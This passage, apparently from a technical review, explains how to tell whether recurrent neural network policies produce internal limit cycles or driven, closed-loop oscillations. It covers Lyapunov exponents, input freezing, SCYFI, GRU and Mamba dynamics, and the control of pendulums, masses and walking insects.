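In the halving unit, the distance halves at every step, so λ is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for every K. The multiplier gives the same value, ln 0.25 divided by two steps. After about 33 steps, a distance of 10⁻⁶ falls to 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so in longer runs the distance has to be rescaled to its original size from time to time and the logarithms added up. Growing distances also need rescaling, because they soon reach the size of the attractor and stop growing.

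A random starting displacement usually has some component in every direction, and over a long run the component that grows fastest or shrinks slowest dominates. One pair of runs therefore estimates only the largest exponent. Estimating the others requires following several displacements and keeping them at right angles to each other.

An oscillator with no input gives a different result. Let r be the distance from the origin and φ the angle, and let

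r′ = r(1 − r²) and φ′ = ω

where a prime denotes the rate of change and ω is constant. Inside the circle r = 1 the state moves outwards, outside it the state moves inwards, and it goes round at constant speed. The derivative of r(1 − r²) is 1 − 3r², which equals −2 at r = 1. A small displacement across the orbit thus shrinks by a factor of e⁻², or about 0.14, per unit of time, and the exponent in this direction is −2. A displacement along the orbit puts the state ahead or behind. Both runs circulate at the same speed, so this gap never changes and the exponent is 0.

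A zero exponent can be hard to recognize in a finite run. Suppose the initial displacement has equal components across the orbit and along it. The component across the orbit disappears within a few units of time, and the total distance falls by a factor of √2 and then stays constant. The finite-time exponent is about −0.34 after one unit of time, −0.035 after 10 and −0.0035 after 100, although the true value is 0. Doubling the length of the run distinguishes this case from a truly negative exponent, because this estimate halves while the estimate of a negative exponent settles at its true value.

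Convergence of the paired runs is a sign of stability in general, since a stable fixed point also has negative exponents, although Li and colleagues call it "the defining signature of limit cycles". A cycle generated within the network in continuous time has one exponent equal to zero, as does quasi-periodic motion on a closed curve. If every exponent of a moving state is negative, something outside the network is probably setting the timing. The state may be a passive response, like that of the halving unit, or the network may have its own oscillation, phase-locked to an outside rhythm. Pals and colleagues describe their trained networks as phase-locked in this way, and all the multipliers of their stable cycles were below 1. The negative exponents that Li and colleagues measured in maze and video-game agents are consistent with either a passive response or phase locking.

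Exact k-step cycles are an exception because they have no neutral direction. For example, the unit h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) has an exponent of about −1.8 on its two-step cycle. So negative exponents do not rule out an internal cycle in networks that update in steps.

The result also depends on whether one disturbs the network and environment together or the network alone. In continuous time with no outside clock, a closed-loop cycle has a zero exponent in the joint system. If one replays the recorded observations to the network alone, the exponents for the same orbit can all be negative.

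### Freezing the input

To test for an internal cycle, researchers can run the policy until it is on the loop, then hold the observation at its current value while continuing to update the hidden state. If the state settles, the loop was either driven by changes in the input or dependent on feedback from the environment, since freezing the observation removes both. In the examples above, the halving unit settles at 2 if the input stays at 1, and at 0 if it stays at 0. The oscillator has no input to freeze, so it keeps oscillating.

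The test run has to be long enough to distinguish a limit cycle from a slow spiral into a stable fixed point. If the largest eigenvalue has a magnitude of 0.99, an oscillation takes about 460 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its initial size, so over 50 steps it would look like a sustained cycle. Comparing the size of the oscillation early and late in the run helps to detect this decay.

A fair test freezes the input at several points around the loop, since a cycle can exist under one constant input and not under another. It should also start from several hidden states, because a stable fixed point and a stable cycle can coexist under the same input. If none of these runs keeps oscillating, an internal cycle is unlikely but not impossible.

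An internal cycle that had locked to an outside rhythm continues after the freeze, usually at its own frequency. Pals and colleagues reached their conclusion about internal oscillations differently. They extracted a function that describes how the reference speeds up or slows down the network's oscillation, and used it to design a simpler network. One group of units in this network oscillates with no connection to the reference, and two other groups couple that oscillation to the reference. The simplified network behaved much like the trained one.

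The outcome of this test is hard to predict from the task. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) trained networks to respond after a delay, a task with no rhythm. Some networks bridged the delay with slow points and others developed limit cycles, depending on the task's structure and the learning rate.

### Searching for cycles directly

Every test so far starts from a loop that someone has already seen. It is also possible to search a network for cycles, including unstable ones that a simulation would never settle on. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, developed an algorithm for this called SCYFI, short for Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points. It works on networks whose units apply a rectifier, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a constant input, the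 update has the form

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + W max(h(t), 0) + b

where A and W are matrices of weights and b is a constant vector. As long as the signs of the units don't change, this is a linear rule. A network with M units has 2ᴹ patterns of signs, and each pattern marks out a region of the state space with its own linear rule.

SCYFI guesses which region each point of a k-step cycle lies in, then solves linear equations for the k points. If the signs of those points match the guess, the cycle is real. Otherwise, SCYFI uses the calculated signs as its next guess, and after a set number of failures it restarts from a random guess.

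A single unit with A = 0.5, W = −2 and b = 1 follows the rule 0.5h + 1 for negative h and −1.5h + 1 for positive h. If we assume a fixed point is negative, solving h = 0.5h + 1 gives h = 2, which contradicts the assumption. If we assume it is positive, solving h = −1.5h + 1 gives h = 0.4, which is a fixed point but is unstable because the slope there is −1.5. If we assume a two-step cycle has one positive and one negative point, we get 6/7 and −2/7, which have the right signs. The cycle's multiplier is the product of the two slopes, −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75, so the cycle is stable. This method gives exact points and multipliers, apart from rounding, and needs no threshold for deciding when a candidate is good enough.

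An exhaustive search for a k-step cycle in a network of M units would consider about 2ᴹᵏ combinations of regions, or about a million for two units and ten steps. SCYFI needed far fewer in practice. In networks with two units, the number of combinations it tried before finding a cycle grew roughly in proportion to k. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues built systems around one known fixed point. The computation needed depended on the eigenvalues, but in what they considered reasonable cases it grew no faster than a power of the number of units. They could prove fast convergence only under certain conditions on the weights.

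Eisenmann and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce the voltage of a neuron from a rodent's cortex. The network had 2²⁰ linear regions, so an exhaustive search for 39-step cycles would involve 2⁷⁸⁰ combinations. SCYFI found a stable 39-step cycle that corresponded to the neuron's repeated firing. They then followed the network's fixed points and cycles through training. At one point a bifurcation destroyed the learned firing and the state diverged towards minus infinity, although the network had been imitating the neuron quite well shortly before. Two snapshots of a policy from nearby stages of training could therefore differ in whether they have a cycle.

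SCYFI's main limitation for recurrent policies is that it requires a network that divides the state space into linear regions, and many policies use smooth functions such as tanh, which don't. It also searches for one cycle length at a time up to a chosen maximum, so it misses longer cycles and quasi-periodic motion, which has no cycle length.

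## Which recurrent architectures can oscillate on their own

Freezing the input tests one trained network at a time. For some architectures, the update equation alone shows whether any choice of weights can produce an internal cycle.

### Vanilla networks

A vanilla recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by a matrix of weights W, adds the weighted observation and a constant vector b, and applies tanh to each unit:

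h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Vo(t) + b)

The single unit with a weight of −2 is a vanilla network with a two-step internal cycle. With two units the motion can be smoother. Set the observation and b to zero, and let W turn the state by 40 degrees and lengthen it by a factor of 1.2:

W = 1.2 × [cos 40°, −sin 40°; sin 40°, cos 40°] ≈ [0.92, −0.77; 0.77, 0.92]

Since tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, the Jacobian at the origin is W itself. Its eigenvalues are a complex pair with magnitude 1.2, so nearby states spiral outwards. They cannot go far, because tanh keeps both units between −1 and 1.

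The state could still come to rest at some other fixed point (x, y). Applying the inverse of tanh to both sides of the update, such a point would have to satisfy

artanh(x) = 0.92x − 0.77y and artanh(y) = 0.77x + 0.92y

If we multiply the first equation by x and the second by y and add them, the terms with 0.77 cancel:

x artanh(x) + y artanh(y) = 0.92(x² + y²)

But artanh(x) is always at least as far from zero as x, so the left-hand side is at least x² + y². The two sides can be equal only if x and y are both zero. The origin is therefore the only fixed point, and since it repels, a state that starts anywhere else never stops moving.

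The eigenvalues have an angle of 40 degrees, which implies a period of 360/40 = 9 steps. In a simulation, the state settles onto a loop shaped like a rounded square, between about 0.74 and 0.78 from the origin. It turns about 359.4 degrees in nine steps, so the average period is 9.015 steps. Every nine steps, the state lands slightly short of where it was, so the points gradually fill in the loop.

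The proof shows only that the motion never stops. The simulation shows that the state follows a closed curve rather than an exact k-step cycle or a chaotic path. As with the one-unit network, adding a constant 3 inside both tanh functions stops the motion. Their slope is then at most about 0.25 at every state the network can reach, so the network contracts. Removing the rotation also stops the motion, because the two units become independent and each settles at 0.66 or −0.66. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, mapped networks of this form numerically and found that they oscillate only if the rotation is strong enough for the given gain.

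### GRUs and LSTMs

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step:

h(t+1) = z ⊙ h(t) + (1 − z) ⊙ tanh(U(r ⊙ h(t)) + Vo(t) + b)

Here ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit, and U is the recurrent weight matrix. The update gate z sets how much of the old state to keep, and the reset gate r sets how much of it enters the tanh. When z is close to 0 and r is close to 1, a GRU is nearly a vanilla network, so it can reproduce the two-unit oscillation.

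Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated Recurrent Units Viewed Through the Lens of Continuous Time Dynamical Systems*, catalogued what small GRUs can do without input. They replaced the step-by-step update with a differential equation:

h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ (tanh(U(r ⊙ h) + b) − h)

In this version, a single unit can have one or two stable fixed points but no cycle. Two units can have up to 11 fixed points, five of them stable, and can also have a stable limit cycle. Jordan and colleagues produced one with a scaled rotation matrix, as in the vanilla example. With a gain of 3, the state settles at the origin when the angle is 60 degrees, and a limit cycle appears when the angle falls to about 47 degrees. As the angle falls further, the cycle grows and slows down until four stable fixed points replace it. In another example, the cycle exists only in a narrow range of values for one bias. It is present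 when the bias is 0.0535, but at 0.0541 it collides with a saddle and disappears. Jordan and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue is complete.

Their continuous version can also behave differently from the GRU that a policy runs. In the example with an angle of 60 degrees, both gates equal 0.5, and using the same weights in the step-by-step equation gives eigenvalues of magnitude 1.09 at the origin. The origin is therefore unstable but still the only fixed point, so the state keeps moving, with a period of roughly ten steps, whereas the continuous version comes to rest. The step-by-step version settles only if the update gate z is above about 0.71, which makes each step smaller. Jordan and colleagues suggest that one can sometimes treat such extra behaviour as a numerical anomaly, but a policy that updates in steps really does behave this way.

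They also trained two-unit GRUs, using supervised learning, to predict 29 steps of a time series from a single observation. The GRUs learned a limit cycle from the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a simplified model of a nerve cell, but had more trouble with continuous attractors. These are lines or rings of fixed points, where the hidden state stays wherever the input leaves it. The GRUs learned a short stretch of slow points for a line and, whatever the initial weights, a finite set of fixed points for a ring. Larger GRUs, with up to 16 units, approximated the ring better.

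A long short-term memory (LSTM) unit stores two numbers, a cell state and a hidden state, so even one unit is a two-dimensional system. Jordan and colleagues expected a single LSTM unit to have a narrower range of behaviour than two GRUs, but they did not analyse it. An LSTM with several units can oscillate. If its forget gates are nearly closed and its other gates are nearly open, the update is approximately h(t+1) = tanh(tanh(Wh(t))). With the matrix W from the vanilla example, the origin again repels nearby states, and the same argument rules out any other fixed point.

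### Mamba and related state-space models

Mamba, which Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced for processing long sequences, is a stack of layers with a much simpler recurrence. Each entry of a layer's state follows

hᵢ(t+1) = aᵢhᵢ(t) + bᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(ΔAᵢ)

The layer uses its current input to calculate the step size Δ, always positive, and the added term bᵢ. Aᵢ is learned and does not depend on the input. By default it is real and negative, so aᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Training cannot change this, because the model stores Aᵢ as −exp(w) and learns w, in the notation of *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024).

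Under constant input, aᵢ and bᵢ are constant too, and the solution is

hᵢ(t) = hᵢ* + aᵢᵗ(hᵢ(0) − hᵢ*), with hᵢ* = bᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)

Each entry therefore moves steadily towards a fixed value without oscillating, though this can take many steps. With Aᵢ = −1 and Δ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.905 and the time constant is 10 steps. Gu and Dao start training with a baseline Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, which gives an entry with Aᵢ = −1 a time constant between 10 and 1,000 steps.

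The same holds for a stack of layers. Between the recurrences, Mamba applies gates, normalisation and a convolution over the last few inputs, and none of these sends anything back to an earlier layer. Once the first layer settles, the input to the second approaches a constant. Let e(t) be the distance of an entry in the second layer from the value it would reach under that constant. Then

|e(t+1)| ≤ a(t)|e(t)| + ε(t)

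where ε(t) is the effect of the remaining change in the input and shrinks to zero. Since a(t) eventually stays below some number less than 1, e(t) shrinks to zero as well. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the whole network settles.

So a standard Mamba policy cannot oscillate on its own under any constant input, whatever its weights. If its hidden state keeps cycling, its input is changing, either because of something external or because the policy's actions affect the environment. If the policy also receives its own last action as an input, the argument applies only if that action is held constant too.

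The halving unit from the previous section, h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t), works like one entry of a Mamba state. Suppose the environment returns an input of −1 whenever h is positive and 1 otherwise. Then h soon alternates between about 0.67 and −0.67, although it would settle if the input were held constant. Li and colleagues observed loops in both Mamba and GRU agents. If the Mamba agents used the standard real-valued form, their loops therefore cannot be internal cycles.

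Grazzi and colleagues proved a related result about parity, the task of reporting whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. When every input is a one, the correct answer alternates at every step, so the network has to oscillate under constant input. They showed that a finite-precision stack of linear recurrent layers cannot do this for sequences of arbitrary length if all its eigenvalues are real and non-negative. When they extended the range of Mamba's factors from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], its accuracy on parity rose from chance to perfect, including on sequences several times longer than those in training.

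Other variants allow complex factors. Mamba uses real numbers by default, but Gu and Dao also offer a complex option. According to *TIDES* (2026), Mamba-3 is the only member of the family whose standard form has complex dynamics. *Mamba-3* (2026) shows that a complex recurrence of this kind is equivalent to a real one that rotates pairs of entries.

| Variant | Factor per step | Response of one layer to constant input |
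|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Mamba-2 | Real, between 0 and 1 | Approaches a fixed value steadily |
| Complex Mamba and Mamba-3 | Complex, magnitude below 1 | Spirals into a fixed value |
| Mamba with the extended range | Real, from −1 to 1 | Can alternate around a fixed value, with shrinking swings unless the factor is exactly −1 |

Even a factor of exactly −1 does not produce a limit cycle. Grazzi and colleagues' solution for parity follows h(t+1) = 1 − h(t) when the input is 1. Starting from 0, the state alternates between 0 and 1, but starting from 0.3, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. As with the frictionless pendulum, its orbit depends on the starting state. No layer that is linear in its own state can produce a limit cycle under constant input, because its oscillations die out, grow without limit or keep their initial size.

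An oscillation that dies out can still be useful. Liang and Song (2026), in *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics*, compared versions of Mamba-3 on the parity task. Scaled accuracy was 100 per cent when the rotation depended on the input, 4 per cent when it was fixed, and 3 per cent when there was no rotation.

### Why training might favour cycles

Networks that can oscillate will not necessarily do so after training. Mikhaeil and colleagues showed that gradients diverge when a network's dynamics are chaotic, which makes chaos hard to learn but does not explain why training would produce cycles rather than fixed points. Park and colleagues argue that periodic and quasi-periodic attractors have an advantage when a network must learn to connect events that are far apart in time.

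When a network's error depends on its state much earlier, gradient descent needs the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one to correct the weights. Over long intervals, this derivative shrinks in every direction if all the Lyapunov exponents are negative, and grows in some direction if any exponent is positive. A useful signal therefore requires the largest exponent to be zero.

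Stable fixed points don't meet this requirement, even when they store information well. A network with two of them can remember one bit for as long as the state stays in the same basin. But the effect of a small change to an early state disappears as the state approaches its fixed point, and so does the gradient.

Continuous attractors have zero Lyapunov exponents, because a state moved along the line or ring stays where it is put. However, almost any small change in the weights destroys these attractors, and training changes the weights constantly. In continuous time, a limit cycle also has a zero exponent, but small changes in the weights only alter its shape and period. Park and colleagues also consider networks with several independent oscillators, whose combined motion is periodic or quasi-periodic. A network of n units can have up to n/2 of them, each with its own zero exponent. If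 the oscillators lock together, only one zero exponent remains. Park and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no other kind of robust dynamics carries learning signals over arbitrarily long times.

To test the idea, they initialized vanilla networks and GRUs with pairs of oscillating units, using the same scaled rotations as in the two-unit example. One task was to reproduce ten symbols after a delay. The table gives the test loss averaged over five networks (lower is better).

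| Network | Initial weights | Delay of 100 steps | Delay of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Standard | 1.86 | 1.99 |
| Vanilla | Oscillating | 0.00016 | 0.05 |
| GRU | Standard | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| GRU | Oscillating | 0.00013 | 0.35 |

Oscillating weights helped in every comparison except the GRU with the longer delay. But Park and colleagues report, without showing the data, that training often ended in a solution that no longer oscillated. Oscillation may therefore help a network learn a task that it later performs without oscillating, so the argument does not predict that trained policies will have cycles.

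The theory assumes very long intervals, gradual learning, and input weak enough that the network mostly follows its own dynamics. The last assumption is doubtful for a policy that receives a new observation at every step. A driven cycle usually has only negative exponents, so it lacks the advantage that Park and colleagues describe. A stable k-step cycle in a network that updates in steps lacks it too. The two-unit example has a zero exponent only while its motion is quasi-periodic, and a small change in its weights can lock it into an exact cycle.

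Park and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for any method that learns in small increments, because the gradient gives the best local direction. Evolution strategies may be an exception, since they compare whole episodes after changing the weights by a finite amount. Such a change can push an early state into a different basin of attraction and affect the reward much later in the episode, even if the derivative is almost zero.

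## Balancing tasks: agents that settle at fixed points

When a balancing policy succeeds, the pole stands upright or the legged robot stands still. The observations then stop changing, so the hidden state can also come to rest. We would therefore expect a trained balancing agent to have a stable fixed point and no limit cycle. The evidence supports this, but balancing agents can also produce rings and oscillations that are easy to mistake for limit cycles.

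### The inverted pendulum

In an early study of how a recurrent policy's dynamics develop during reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues trained agents to hold a pendulum upright by applying a torque. Each agent had a vanilla recurrent network of 64 units that fed two small networks, one that chose the torque and one that predicted future reward. They trained the agents with policy gradients, a family of methods, including PPO, that use sampled episodes to estimate how to change the weights to raise the expected reward. Some agents observed the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, while others observed only the angle and had to infer the velocity from memory. Training lasted 100 updates of 1,024 simulated steps each.

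Both kinds of agent learned to separate states that need positive torque from those that need negative torque. The boundary was sharper in the agents that observed velocity.

In the angle-only agents, a stable fixed point appeared early in training and gradually moved towards the hidden states that correspond to an upright pendulum. An unstable fixed point appeared later and moved to the states for a pendulum hanging straight down. This is the reverse of a pendulum without a motor, which is stable when hanging and unstable when upright.

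These are fixed points of the network alone, so their stability does not show whether the pendulum stays up. Huang and colleagues do not say which observation they held constant to find the fixed points.

One analysis compared the position of the stable fixed point with the agent's reward in five training runs. The further the point was from its final position, the more reward the agent still had to gain, and the relationship was statistically significant. But both quantities are measured relative to the end of training, so both are zero there by definition. They would correlate in any run where the fixed point and the reward gradually approach their final values. A stronger test would be to move the fixed point artificially and check whether the reward changes.

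The network's memory also grew longer and then shorter, as measured by its five longest time constants (how many steps a disturbance lasts). Huang and colleagues call this pattern "explore then compress". They suggest that the network first collects information over long periods and later keeps only what it needs. This is plausible, because a few recent angles are enough to estimate the velocity, but they did not test whether the agents used the longer memory while they had it.

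### A ring without a cycle

During training, the hidden states of the angle-only agents came to form a ring in the first two principal components. When Huang and colleagues coloured each point by the pendulum's angle, the colours ran around the ring in order, so the ring encodes the angle. Without the colours, a limit cycle could produce the same plot.

The pendulum agent's state follows the pendulum's angle around the ring, whereas a state on a limit cycle keeps going around. If the pendulum swings directly from hanging to upright and stays there, the state travels halfway around the ring and stops. If the pendulum rocks back and forth by a few degrees, the state moves back and forth along a short arc. Episodes that start from different angles can together cover the whole ring even if none of them completes a lap.

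The stable fixed point is further evidence against a limit cycle, which cannot pass through a fixed point. The ring does not appear to be a continuous attractor either, because Huang and colleagues describe only two fixed points.

If the pendulum kept spinning over the top, it would keep driving the hidden state around the ring. This could be a closed-loop cycle, but the agent would be failing at its task.

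One can test whether a ring encodes the pendulum's angle by holding the pendulum still at several angles. If it does, the hidden state should settle at a different point on the ring for each angle.

Some of the same researchers later developed a method for separating a network's own dynamics from its response to input. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit a linear model to recordings of the state x and the input u, usually after transforming them into a higher-dimensional space:

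x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes how the input affects it. The method then rotates one system's coordinates to match another's as closely as possible and compares their A and B matrices separately. In simulations where some systems shared A and others shared B, it distinguished the two kinds of similarity using observations of only 2 of the 20 dimensions.

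In a blog post on *InputDSA*, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe applying the method to 15 agents trained to find the source of an odour. They report that the five best agents differed clearly from the five worst in their response to input, but not significantly in their own dynamics. An analysis of these networks under constant input could easily have missed why the best agents succeeded.

### A mass whose velocity is hidden

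InputDSA treats the inputs as given, although an agent's actions partly determine them. In a simple enough task, the analysis can include this feedback exactly. Researchers have done this for a 100-unit network whose task is to push a mass along a line and bring it to rest at a target. Each episode lasts 50 steps, and the network observes the mass's position p but not its velocity v.

The mass follows

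p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

where u is the push, and the target is at p = 0. The theory assumes a linear network:

h(t+1) = Wh(t) + m p(t+1) and u(t) = z·h(t)

Here W holds the recurrent weights, m the input weights and z the output weights. The dot means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Training reduces the average of p² + v² over the episode. It uses the exact gradient of this average, calculated by differentiating through the environment, whereas the pendulum agents had to estimate a gradient from rewards.

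If s is the joint state, made up of p, v and the 100 numbers in h, then

s(t+1) = Ps(t), with P = [A, Bzᵀ; mCA, W]

The block A = [1, 1; 0, 1] describes how the mass moves when nothing pushes it. The block Bzᵀ adds the network's push to the velocity, and mCA feeds the next position back to the network. The joint system is stable if every eigenvalue of P has magnitude below 1.

The eigenvalues of W do not determine this. For example, a two-unit network with W = [0, 0; 1, 0] and m = (1, 0) stores the current position in the first unit and the previous position in the second. Both eigenvalues of W are 0, so without input the network retains nothing after two steps. The table shows the effect of changing only the output weights.

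| Output weights z | Push on the mass | Largest eigenvalue magnitude of P |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 1 |
| (−0.04, 0) | −0.04 × position | 1.02 |
| (−0.24, 0.2) | −0.04 × position − 0.2 × last change in position | 0.90 |

The second controller makes the mass oscillate more and more widely, and the third brings it to rest. W is identical in both, so no analysis of W could distinguish them. The third controller works because it gets the velocity from the last change in position and uses it to slow the mass down.

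### Three stages of learning

The 100-unit network starts with small recurrent weights, so in the first stage we can treat W as zero. The network then has no memory, and h(t) is just m p(t). The push is σp(t), where σ = z·m, and the joint system reduces to

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) and v(t+1) = v(t) + σp(t)

Its eigenvalues satisfy (λ − 1)² = σ, so

λ = 1 ± √σ

If σ is positive, the network pushes the mass away from the target, and one eigenvalue is real and above 1. If σ is negative, the network pulls the mass back, and the eigenvalues are a complex pair with magnitude √(1 + |σ|), which is also above 1. If σ is 0, the mass keeps moving at its initial velocity. No value of σ brings the mass to rest, because the network acts like a spring with no friction.

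Training makes σ negative. For σ = −0.04, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.2i, with a magnitude of about 1.02 and an angle of about 0.197 radians. The mass oscillates with a period of about 32 steps, and its amplitude grows by a factor of 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, in one episode.

Over a short episode, this is still much better than doing nothing. If the mass starts at the target with a velocity of 1 and is never pushed, it is 50 units away after 50 steps. With σ = −0.04, it stays within about 11 units of the target during that time. Training on 50-step episodes therefore rewards the pull towards the target, even though the pull makes the joint system unstable. In a 200-step episode, the growing oscillation would reach nearly 250 units, compared with 200 for an unpushed mass.

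The oscillation depends on feedback through the environment, but it is not a closed-loop limit cycle because the joint system is linear. Its oscillations can only grow, die out or keep their initial size, as in a linear layer under constant input.

Limiting the push does not turn the growing oscillation into a limit cycle here, although tanh does this in the two-unit vanilla network. If the push is −0.04 tanh(p), each step multiplies a small area in the plane of position and velocity by 1 plus the slope of 0.04 tanh(p). This factor is always more than 1, but areas must shrink near a stable cycle. A stable cycle is therefore possible only if the network supplies damping, which requires memory.

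In the second stage, the recurrent weights develop this memory. The trained W has one dominant eigenvalue and the others stay near zero, so the theory approximates it by the product of two vectors, W = uvᵀ, which is called a rank-one matrix. The joint eigenvalues that matter then satisfy

(λ − v·u)[(λ − 1)² − z·m] = (z·u)(v·m)

The right-hand side measures how strongly the observed position affects the push through the memory W. When it is zero, the solutions are the network's own eigenvalue v·u and the unstable pair from the first stage. A nonzero value shifts the solutions and can move the pair inside the unit circle.

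The loss hardly improves during this stage because a stronger pull reduces the error early in the episode but makes the oscillation grow faster, which increases the error later. The complex pair zigzags inwards. To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks from the same initial weights with different episode lengths. Short episodes moved the pair outwards and long ones moved it inwards. Adam, a training algorithm that averages recent gradients, removed the zigzag, but the loss could still stall for a while.

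By the end of the second stage, the mass still oscillates around the target but eventually settles. In the third stage, the cost falls again. The complex pair of eigenvalues moves further inwards, a real eigenvalue grows, and the mass reaches the target quickly without oscillating. With a penalty for large pushes, the final controller produced more oscillation, but the mass still settled, so the joint system has a stable fixed point in both cases.

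For comparison, the researchers trained a network without this feedback. It learned to copy the outputs of a controller that had already learned the task, using inputs that its own actions could not affect. Its output weights grew early in training because an unstable pull had no effect on those inputs. When the researchers tested the network on the real task during training, its loss rose to a peak before falling.

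The four products in the equation for λ also appear in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026), a study of rank-one linear networks trained to filter a noisy signal, with no environment to control. The products completely determine such a network's output, but six other quantities, including the lengths of the four vectors, affect how it learns. Ger and Barak built two networks with identical activity and outputs and trained both on the same task, but only one stalled on a plateau. Two policies with the same fixed points and eigenvalues could therefore develop differently with further training.

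### Following a moving target

The researchers who studied the mass also trained a linear network on a task from human motor control, moving a cursor in two dimensions to follow a target. The network observed the positions of the cursor and target and controlled the cursor's acceleration. The target's motion combined sine waves at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cycles per second.

The network learned the frequencies one at a time, starting with the slowest. The loss fell in steps, and at each step the network learned a new frequency and the eigenvalues of W changed. While learning the second frequency, the network temporarily got worse at the first. People who practised the same task with mirror-reversed control also learned the slower frequencies first, with similar relative timing.

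The target's motion repeats every 10 seconds, so the hidden state of an agent that has learned to follow it repeats too. This is a driven cycle, since the timing comes from the target. If the target stopped, the network and cursor would both come to rest, provided the joint system they form was stable.

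## Walking: from evolved controllers to trained quadrupeds

When an agent walks at a steady speed, its leg movements repeat. Its observations then repeat too, and its hidden state normally does the same, so we should expect the hidden state to follow a loop. The source of the rhythm is harder to identify. The network may have an internal cycle, or the gait may be a closed-loop cycle, in which each leg movement produces the sensor readings that trigger the next movement. Researchers first compared these two cases in simulated insects with evolved networks.

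### Legs evolved with and without sensors

Beer and Gallagher (1992), in *Evolving Dynamical Neural Networks for Adaptive Behavior*, used a genetic algorithm to design neural network controllers for a simulated six-legged insect. A genetic algorithm scores a population of candidate networks and builds the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the best ones. The score was the distance the insect walked in a fixed time, and it did not specify how the legs should move. Three of each leg's five neurons were motor neurons, which controlled the foot and the leg's forward and backward swing. The other two had no assigned role.

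The networks ran in continuous time. The state yᵢ of neuron i followed

τᵢyᵢ′ = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

where τᵢ sets how fast the neuron responds, wⱼᵢ is the weight from neuron j, bⱼ is a constant, σ squashes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and Iᵢ is the input from a sensor that measures the leg's angle.

In his 1995 paper on agents and environments as coupled systems, Beer compared leg controllers that had evolved under three conditions.

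| Sensor during evolution | Beer's name for the result | Source of the rhythm | Without the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | Reflexive pattern generator | Closed-loop cycle through the leg | Stepping stops |
| Never present | Central pattern generator | Internal cycle | Stepping continues as before |
| Sometimes present | Mixed pattern generator | Internal cycle, adjusted by the sensor | Stepping continues |

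Two of these outcomes follow from the conditions. A network with no changing input can move a leg back and forth only if it has an internal cycle, so any network that evolved to walk without sensors must have one. The same applies to a network that sometimes has to walk without its sensor. But a network that always has a sensor can walk with or without an internal cycle, and the one Beer analysed had no rhythm of its own. Such networks were never tested without the sensor during evolution, so there was no selection for the ability to produce a rhythm without it.

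A one-unit controller shows how a leg can step without an internal cycle. Let θ be the leg's angle, positive when the leg points forwards, and let

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) − θ(t)) and θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1h(t+1)

The leg swings forwards when h is positive and backwards when h is negative. If we hold θ constant, h settles at a fixed point, because a single unit with a positive recurrent weight approaches its final value from one side. For angles between about −0.53 and 0.53, the unit has two stable fixed points, one positive and one negative. Suppose h is near the positive one and the leg is moving forwards. When θ passes 0.53, this fixed point disappears, and h falls towards the negative one over the next several steps. The leg then swings backwards, and the same process happens in reverse when θ passes −0.53. In a simulation, the leg swings between about 0.85 and −0.85 with a period of about 41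 steps.

If the sensor fails and the unit receives 0 instead of θ, h settles at 0.96 or −0.96, and the leg moves in one direction until it reaches the end of its range. Beer similarly explained that the changing leg angle in his reflexive controller kept altering the network's fixed points, so the network was always moving toward one without staying there.

The one-unit stepper also recovers from disturbances. If a push moves the leg forwards by 0.3 in the middle of its forward swing, the system returns to the same cycle within half a period, about three steps ahead of where it would have been. A walking agent's recovery from a push is therefore not evidence that its network has an internal rhythm.

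In a mixed pattern generator, the network moves the leg, and the leg's angle feeds back as a periodic input that can speed up or slow down the network's own oscillation. Gallagher (2001), in *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, analysed nearly 400 single-leg networks that had evolved with unreliable sensors and in bodies whose physical properties could change. He described general principles that covered all the resulting mixed pattern generators, so this type of controller is not peculiar to one evolutionary run.

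### Central pattern generators and reflexes

The term "central pattern generator" comes from biology, where it means a neuron or group of neurons that can produce rhythmic activity without rhythmic sensory input. Biologists have found such rhythms by recording from isolated animal nervous systems. Isolating the nervous system is the biological version of the input-freezing test and has the same limitation. It shows that the neurons can oscillate alone, but an intact animal might still depend on its senses to time its steps.

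In *Decentralized control of insect walking*, Schilling and Cruse (2020) question the influential idea that insects need central pattern generators to control the rhythm of their legs. They propose a simple neural network as an alternative explanation for a wide range of behavioural and neurophysiological findings.

Reflexes can be enough to make a robot walk. In his doctoral thesis, Geng (2007) combined the physical properties of a two-legged robot with a small network of reflexes, governed mainly by local sensor signals. The robot walked stably and compensated for small disturbances without a controller prescribing the position or path of its joints. In another design, each leg of a six-legged robot has a single neuron that receives feedback from the leg, and all the neurons have the same symmetric connections. In one limiting case, the neurons do not oscillate on their own, and sensory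 feedback alone coordinates the legs.

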